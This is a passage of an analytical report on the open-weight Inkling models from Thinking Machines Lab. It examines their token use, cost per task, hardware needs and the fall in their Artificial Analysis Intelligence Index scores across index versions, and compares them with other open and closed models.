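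Artificial Analysis's *Inkling* page rates the model somewhat verbose, even though it uses 40% fewer tokens than GLM-5.2, because the page compares it with all open-weight models above 150 billion parameters. Some of those models answer without reasoning first and write much less, which lowers the median. The label can also change as new models join the group. A later version of the page, Artificial Analysis's *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Inkling (Xhigh)*, lists 140 million tokens for both Inkling and the median, and rates Inkling fairly concise.

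### Prices and the missing cost per task

At launch, Inkling cost $1.87 per million input tokens and $4.68 per million output tokens on Tinker. Those prices applied to a 64,000-token context window, which limited how much text the model could handle at once. With a 256,000-token window, both prices doubled, to $3.74 and $9.36. Z.ai charged $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2.

These prices give the cost of the output alone:

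Inkling, smaller window: 25,000 × $4.68 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.12

Inkling, larger window: 25,000 × $9.36 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.23

GLM-5.2: 43,000 × $4.40 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.19

Inkling's output cost less than GLM-5.2's at the lower rate and more at the higher rate. At least part of the index requires the larger window because each AA-LCR question includes about 100,000 tokens of documents. Long agentic runs can also exceed the smaller window.

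Output is less than half of GLM-5.2's $0.46 per task. Most of the rest is input, which includes text that the service has already processed and can reuse from a cache at a discount:

Cost = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

Input grows quickly in agentic tests because the model processes the whole history again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 34-step job uses about 0.6 million input tokens in total, and an 81-step job about 3.3 million. Artificial Analysis reported that Inkling Small averaged 34 turns and Inkling 81 on AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects. On a newer version of the index with many long tasks, Inkling processed 4.63 billion input tokens and generated 80 million, according to another copy of the firm's *Inkling* page. At the prices listed there, output made up 7% to 29% of the bill, depending on how much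 of the input came from the cache.

Artificial Analysis gave no cost per task for Inkling in its launch announcement, but GLM-5.1's cost allows a rough estimate. GLM-5.1 cost $0.25 per task at the same prices as GLM-5.2, with about $0.11 for output and $0.14 for input. If Inkling processed as much input as GLM-5.1 and used the cache equally well, a task would have cost about $0.30 at the lower Tinker rate and $0.60 at the higher one. GLM-5.2 cost $0.46 per task, so Inkling may not have been cheaper despite its shorter answers.

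Artificial Analysis measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.04 per task in mid-June and $0.05 a day later. Inkling's output alone cost more than twice either figure. DeepSeek V4 Pro generates about 12,000 more tokens per task than Inkling, but its prices are so low that the extra tokens add little to its cost.

Inkling was also available for less elsewhere, because any company may host an open-weight model. LLM Reference lists it at $1.00 for input and $4.05 for output on Baseten, a hosting service, and Artificial Analysis later recorded the same prices for Thinking Machines Lab's own service. On the same assumptions as before, those prices lower the estimate to about $0.20 per task. The lab also advertised a temporary 50% discount on Tinker at launch, and Artificial Analysis did not state whether the launch prices it recorded included that discount.

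### The effort sweep and the one-third claim

In simplified form, the charge for tokens that taught Inkling to control its length works as follows:

Reward = task score − c × number of tokens

Here c is the penalty per token. When it is high, extra reasoning increases the reward only if it improves the expected score by more than the penalty for the added tokens, so training favours shorter attempts. Inkling's reasoning also became terser over time, dropping words needed only for grammar. The lab says the reward did not target this style, though a penalty on every token favours it.

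An effort sweep runs the same test at several effort settings and plots the score against the number of tokens used. The lab did this for Inkling at settings from 0.2 to 0.99 on Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam and IFBench. The curve is more useful to a buyer than a single score at maximum effort, because the last few points can take many more tokens. On the newer index, Inkling's second-highest setting scored only one point lower than its highest and used 38 million tokens instead of 80 million, though both scores were low.

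Raising the effort setting doesn't always help. Hugging Face tried Inkling on five questions it had photographed from a screen. On one about an infographic, Inkling answered wrongly at medium effort with 1,378 tokens and correctly at high effort with 3,859. At maximum effort, it ran out of its 6,000-token budget. Five questions are too few to recommend a setting, but extra reasoning can clearly cause a failure when there is a hard limit on length.

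The lab's main efficiency claim is that Inkling matches Nemotron 3 Ultra on Terminal-Bench with a third of the tokens. Inkling also has fewer active parameters, 41 billion against 55 billion, so the saving in computation would be larger still. The lab estimates the computation needed to generate an answer as follows:

Output computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × output tokens

By this formula, Inkling would need about a quarter of Nemotron's computation (1/3 × 41/55 ≈ 0.25). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) vs. Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists Nemotron's output at $2.60 per million tokens. With a third as many tokens, Inkling's output would cost 40% less than Nemotron's at the lower Tinker rate and 20% more at the higher one.

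The claim depends heavily on the harness. In the lab's table, Inkling led Nemotron by 7.4 points at nearly full effort, so the lab could lower the effort considerably before Inkling lost its lead. When Artificial Analysis ran Inkling in Terminus 2, it scored only about a point above Nvidia's result for the compressed Nemotron, so even a small cut in effort might put Inkling behind. The saving also doesn't extend to all agentic work. At maximum effort, Inkling scored higher than Nemotron on both GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking, but it used slightly more tokens on GDPval-AA (28,600 against 27,200) and slightly fewer on τ³-Banking.

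A fair test would run Inkling and Nemotron in the same harness on the same tasks, with equal limits on time and turns and the same penalty for copied solutions. It would vary both models' reasoning budgets, since Nemotron might also keep most of its score with fewer tokens. It would also count tokens from failed attempts. Token counts would still be an imperfect measure because models divide text into tokens differently.

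Comparing speed or running costs requires more controls. Raschka would hold constant the compression, hardware, attention software, number of simultaneous requests and distribution of experts across chips. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Nemotron and its peers on Terminal-Bench with limits on the number of turns, and Nemotron finished tasks much faster because it generates text quickly. A model that writes three times as much at three times the speed takes the same time, so a buyer who cares about waiting time would need to measure it directly.

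### Inkling Small and the role of size

Inkling Small came within a point of Inkling on the July index with less than a third as many parameters, both total and active. By Thinking Machines Lab's formula, it used a little over a quarter as much computation per task as Inkling to generate its answers. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis and the lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

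| Test | Inkling | Inkling Small |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1238 Elo | 1269 Elo |
| AA-Briefcase | 839 Elo | 917 Elo |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Artificial Analysis | 55% | 55% |
| Toolathlon Verified | 45.5% | 54.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.7% | 31.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| CritPt | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| SciCode | 46.1% | 48.7% |
| τ³-Banking | 23.7% | 15.5% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 40% | 31% |
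| AA-Omniscience, net score | 2 | −9 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 43.9% | 20.6% |

The smaller model led Inkling on AA-Briefcase largely because the judges preferred the look of its files. It met 20% of the grading criteria, and Inkling met 19%. It also finished in less than half as many turns, which affects cost.

Inkling Small fell furthest behind in factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis notes that lower accuracy is typical of models with fewer total parameters, which have less room to store facts. Inkling Small had a slightly lower hallucination rate, 57% against 63%, but it answered fewer questions correctly.

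The lab had published scores for a preview of Inkling Small on 15 July, so the effect of further training can be seen at a fixed model size. After two more weeks of reinforcement learning on agentic coding, the model's score on the lab's own Terminal-Bench runs rose from 52.7% to 64.7%, though changes to the harness may have contributed. Its SimpleQA score barely moved, from 20.9% to 20.6%, so the extra training evidently improved its coding without adding factual knowledge.

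Like the comparison with GLM-5.2, Inkling Small's score suggests that a lack of parameters did not hold Inkling back. But comparing the two Inkling models does not isolate the effect of size, because Inkling Small also had better pretraining and was trained partly by on-policy distillation from Inkling during post-training. In this method, the smaller model writes its own answers, and training moves its word choices closer to those the larger model would make. A new model of Inkling's size with the improved pretraining might beat both.

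DeepSeek's original V4 Flash, with 284 billion total parameters, also scored 40, but it got 34.1% on SimpleQA and 22.9% on τ³-Banking, so Inkling Small's weaknesses there can't be due to size alone. On 31 July, the updated V4 Flash scored 50, nine points above Inkling and one below GLM-5.2. Willison gives the updated V4 Flash's size as 304 billion parameters and its price as $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output. That is cheaper than even Inkling Small, which Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* lists at $0.30 and $1.20.

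### Memory and hardware

Inkling's size matters much more to anyone who wants to run it on their own machines, which have to hold all 975 billion parameters. The space they take up is easy to estimate:

Memory for parameters = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The full version stores each parameter in two bytes and takes up 1.95 terabytes. The compressed version, in Nvidia's NVFP4 format, uses about half a byte per parameter and takes up roughly 490 gigabytes. Hugging Face's requirements are somewhat higher because the system also needs working memory, for example to keep track of the conversation.

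| Version | Memory | Nvidia B300 chips | Older H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, full | 2 TB | 8 | 16 |
| Inkling, compressed | 600 GB | 4 | 8 |
| Inkling Small, full | 600 GB | 4 | 8 |
| Inkling Small, compressed | 180 GB | 1 | 2 |

A company with 600 gigabytes can therefore run either the compressed Inkling or the full Inkling Small. The smaller model would generate text with far less computation, so the larger one makes sense mainly for factual recall, customer service or audio, where its lead is only a point or two. The software company Unsloth has compressed Inkling much further, to about one bit per parameter. That version is 86% smaller but retains only about 74% of the original's accuracy by one measure, so the July score is a poor guide to how well it works.

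Owning or renting the hardware saves money only if it stays busy. Hugging Face offers a ready-made setup for the compressed Inkling Small at $22 an hour, which generates about 140 tokens per second for a single user. At that speed, a million tokens cost roughly $44, compared with $1.20 for output on the lab's service. The setup can serve many users at once, but it would need to generate about 36 times as much text to match that price.

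## The same model scored again on harder tests

Inkling's score on the Intelligence Index fell from 41 in July 2026 to 12 in November, or 11 at the lower "high" effort setting. The downloadable model had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced, removed or revised every test in the index. Raschka cautions in *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Of Inkling's 40.8 points in July, 36.1 came from eight tests that the index no longer uses in the same form. Only AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, was largely unchanged.

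### What changed from August to October

| Version | Start | Main changes | Weight on private tests or answers | Inkling's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 16 June | | about 20% | 41 |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | New graders, corrected τ³-Banking | about 20% | 41 or 42 (estimate) |
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in, GPQA Diamond out | 40% | about 32 (estimate) |
| 4.3 | later in September | Harder Terminal-Bench, AutomationBench-AA in place of τ³-Banking | 45% | 25 |
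| 5.0 | 27 October | Nine tests in four equal categories | 60% | 12 |

The August update changed little, and larger changes began in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, then brought parts of version 5 forward because the best models were improving quickly. It also wanted more private tests, which labs can't train on. It added AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects, with 15% of the weight, and dropped GPQA Diamond because the leading models' scores were too high to tell them apart.

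GDP.pdf, made by the data company Surge AI, entered with 10%. It sets 100 tasks based on long professional documents, 4,592 pages in all. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, about 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of them. If a model meets each criterion with probability p, and the criteria are independent, then:

P(passing a task) = p¹³

If the criteria were independent, a model that meets 82% of them would pass about 8% of the tasks, and one that meets 92% would pass about 34%. These pass rates are close to the scores of Inkling Small (8.0%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (33.2%). Real criteria are not independent, but the example shows how all-or-nothing marking can turn a moderate difference in quality into a large difference in score.

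In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, which uses 657 unpublished tasks from the software company Zapier. The model works in simulated business applications such as email, spreadsheets and sales software. Its score on each task is the share of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks one of the task's rules. Artificial Analysis also replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 harder tasks and uses a different harness.

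Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)* lists Inkling at 25 without naming the version of the index. Another Artificial Analysis page lists Inkling at 25 and Inkling Small at 26. The published weights for version 4.3 give 25.2 for Inkling and 26.2 for Inkling Small, using Inkling Small's results in place of Inkling's on GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0. The weights for version 4.2 give about 32 for both models, so the score of 25 almost certainly comes from version 4.3.

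Inkling had lost 16 points by then, about seven of them between versions 4.2 and 4.3, when Artificial Analysis changed only 15% of the index. Terminal-Bench 2.1 contributed 5.5 points to Inkling's score under version 4.2, and its replacement probably contributed less than 0.1.

### The tests in version 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October. The new version removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR and added two agentic tests. FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, has 132 private tasks in real software projects and grades the model on whether a project's maintainer would accept its change. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks that the model carries out in a terminal. HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, replaced Humanity's Last Exam. A November patch, version 5.0.1, regraded the physics test CritPt.

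The table gives Inkling Small's results at its "high" setting, where it scores 10 overall. Artificial Analysis reported the best scores in October, when version 5 came out.

| Component | Weight | Private tests or answers | Inkling Small | Best model | Points for Inkling Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | yes | 770 Elo | 1812 Elo | 2.03 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | yes | 4.1% | 78% | 0.21 |
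| GDP.pdf | 5% | no | 8.0% | 33% | 0.40 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | yes | 1.5% | 46% | 0.23 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | no | 0.5% | 67% | 0.05 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | no | 0.0% | 63% | 0.00 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | yes | 9.5% | 72% | 0.95 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | 10% | yes | 30.5% | – | 3.05 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, non-hallucination | 5% | yes | 36.7% | – | 1.84 |
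| HLE-Diamond | 10% | no | 8.4% | 68% | 0.84 |
| Total | 100% | | | | 9.60 |

Artificial Analysis runs each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task three times, so 0.5% is one success in 198 attempts. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Inkling Small failed all 210 attempts. The two coding tests and Terminal-Bench-Science make up 40% of the index, and Inkling Small earned about 0.3 points from the three combined. Half of its index score came from AA-Omniscience.

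Inkling's 12 points probably break down similarly. At Inkling's July rates, AA-Omniscience would contribute about 5.9 points and AA-Briefcase about 2.5. The remaining tests, which carry 70% of the weight, would then add only 3.6 points, an average score of about 5%.

### Why the score fell

Harder tasks are one explanation, but they should lower other models' scores too. The table lists models that Artificial Analysis scored under more than one version of the index, each at its highest effort setting with a published score.

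| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | – | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | – | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 60 | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 59 | 47 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 55 | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 45 | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | – |
| Inkling | 41 | 25 | 12 |
| Inkling Small | 40 | 26 | 13 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 38 | – | 12 |

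Every model scored under both 4.1 and 4.3 lost points, so the September tests were harder in general. Claude Fable 5 lost a sixth of its score and GPT-5.6 Sol a fifth, while Inkling and MiMo-V2.5-Pro each lost almost two fifths. MiMo, a Chinese model, was one point ahead of Inkling in July and stayed one point ahead on the new tests.

Inkling and GLM-5.3 each lost 13 points under version 5, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra gained four points. GLM-5.3 led Inkling by 20 points under both version 4.3 and version 5. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, led Inkling by ten points in July.

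Very hard tests also make weak models look alike. Suppose one model's odds of success are always 1.5 times another's. If the weaker model solves 50% of the tasks, the stronger one solves 60%. On tasks so hard that the weaker model solves only 2%, the stronger one solves about 3%, so its lead shrinks from ten points to one. Most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science. The tie between Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra at 12 therefore doesn't show that they are equally good at the easier work in the July index.

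Some of Inkling's July score could also have come from public test questions in its training data. Private tests would remove that advantage, but they don't seem to be the main reason the score fell, since Inkling Small did as badly on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 as on the private FrontierCode. This is weak evidence, because the new public tests probably came out too late to be in its training data.

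HLE-Diamond allows a better check because it refines an exam whose questions were already public. At its higher setting, Inkling Small scored 33% on the original exam and 12% on HLE-Diamond. Memorised answers should have helped on both, so the drop is more likely due to harder questions. Measuring the effect of exposure properly would require public and private questions of equal difficulty, which the index doesn't provide.

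Inkling's score fell because version 5 replaced the tests inside the categories, not because it changed the category weights. Version 5's equal weights would have raised Inkling's July score slightly. Both Inkling models scored around 50% on the July coding tests, but Inkling Small scored no more than 5% on their replacements, even with FrontierCode run at its higher setting.

One revised test, CritPt v2, became easier. It lets models run Python code, and Inkling Small scored 34% at its higher setting, up from 8% on the original. But the index uses only 40 of the 70 problems, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts.

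The choice of skills affects the order of the models more than it affects the size of the fall. Artificial Analysis removed τ³-Banking, which had helped Inkling most against Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling Small, and added AA-Briefcase, on which both had beaten Inkling. Under version 5, Nemotron has caught up with Inkling, and Inkling Small leads Inkling by 13 to 12. At the "high" setting, Inkling leads Inkling Small by 11 to 10. These differences are small, so the two Inkling models are about equal on these tests.

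The score of 12 on the harder tests does not make the July score of 41 wrong. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to its era and that judging all past models by one set is a mistake. The 41 is still more useful to a company that needs a model for the kind of work tested in July, while the 12 is more relevant to long, unsupervised projects.

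### The end of Inkling's lead in the US

Inkling probably lost first place among American open-weight models in September, when Inkling Small scored a point higher on version 4.3, a difference within the margin of error. It fell behind much more clearly on 15 October, when Meta released the weights of a new model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones, so the model is smaller than Inkling overall but uses almost the same number per token.

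Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the version of the index then in use, 14 points more than Inkling. The score appears in a Chinese news report, 智东西's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* ("America's strongest open-source model was just released! Would it rank only seventh in China?", 2026). The report also lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46 and GLM-5.3 at 45.

Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". He added that without it and Beam, a model the American lab Reflection announced the same week, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. That means Inkling, which ranked sixth among open-weight models at its release, was below 20th by mid-October. New tests lowered Inkling's score, but most of its fall in rank came from new competitors.

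Thinking Machines Lab had thus held the American lead for at most three months, counting Inkling and Inkling Small together. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the lab's next model scored 31 on 5 November, 18 points above Inkling Small. The new model has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active.

| Measure | Inkling Small | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
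| AA-Briefcase | 912 Elo | 1527 Elo |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 46% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 5% | 25% |
| HLE-Diamond | 12% | 29% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 32% | 34% |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | 61% | 27% |
| Output tokens per task | 37,000 | 150,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.20 | $1.18 |

Inkling 2 Small hallucinates less mainly because it attempts 53% of the factual questions, down from 77% for its predecessor. It scores higher on agentic tests but uses about four times as many output tokens, losing some of the brevity the lab advertised in July. The lab also dropped audio input, one of the original Inkling's clearest strengths.

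The lab did not release the weights at launch but planned to publish them under Apache 2.0 the following week, after outside safety testing (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Amazon (2026) listed the model as open-weight on 1 December, which suggests the weights had been released by then. If so, Thinking Machines Lab probably regained the American lead for two or three weeks in November.

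The lab also released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) explains that the model passes each token through some of its layers three times, so it works as if it had more than its roughly 26 billion parameters. Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the index, eight points more than Inkling, which has about 37 times as many parameters.

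Amazon took the lead among American open-weight models on 1 December with Ergo, which is designed for programming and other agentic work. A public leaderboard lists Ergo at 70.0% on AutomationBench-AA, ahead of Muse Spark Open at 49.7% and Inkling 2 Small at 45.6%. Ergo scored 21.3% in Amazon's own runs of Terminal-Bench-Science, while Muse Spark Open and Inkling 2 Small both scored below 3%. Amazon chose the comparisons, but Raschka also ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models, using results from Artificial Analysis.

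### The gap between open and closed models

Version 5 also widened the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the best open-weight models. A few days before version 5 came out, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI's new model had scored 55, three points below Opus 5.5. Under version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Opus 5.5 still scored 58, so the gap grew to 12 points within a week, though neither model had changed.

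Kimi's weights were not yet available. Among models that people could already download, GLM-5.3 and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tied for first with a score of 32. That was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and also below Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model. GLM-5.3 had trailed Opus 5.5 by 13 points under the old version, so its gap doubled.

Three of the index's new tests account for most of Kimi's 12-point deficit to Opus 5.5. Opus led by 25 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science, 31 on HLE-Diamond and at least 18 on FrontierCode, and these leads together are worth about 9.5 index points. Kimi scored higher than any other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how much weight the index gives to scientific work, expert questions and acceptable code.

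Inkling has open weights, but it cost more per task on the new index than OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis's *Inkling* page gives an average cost of $1.35 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 and scored 55.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in time. He uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched alongside version 5 to follow models on one continuous scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score:

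Lag = current date − date a closed model first reached the same score

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier, and the best American one about six. These lags grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released, and Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The true lags may be longer, since closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

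Even with a six-month lag, Ergo shows fast progress for American open-weight models. When Inkling came out in July, Claude Fable 5 was already available and far ahead. By December, an American model that anyone could download had caught up with Fable 5.
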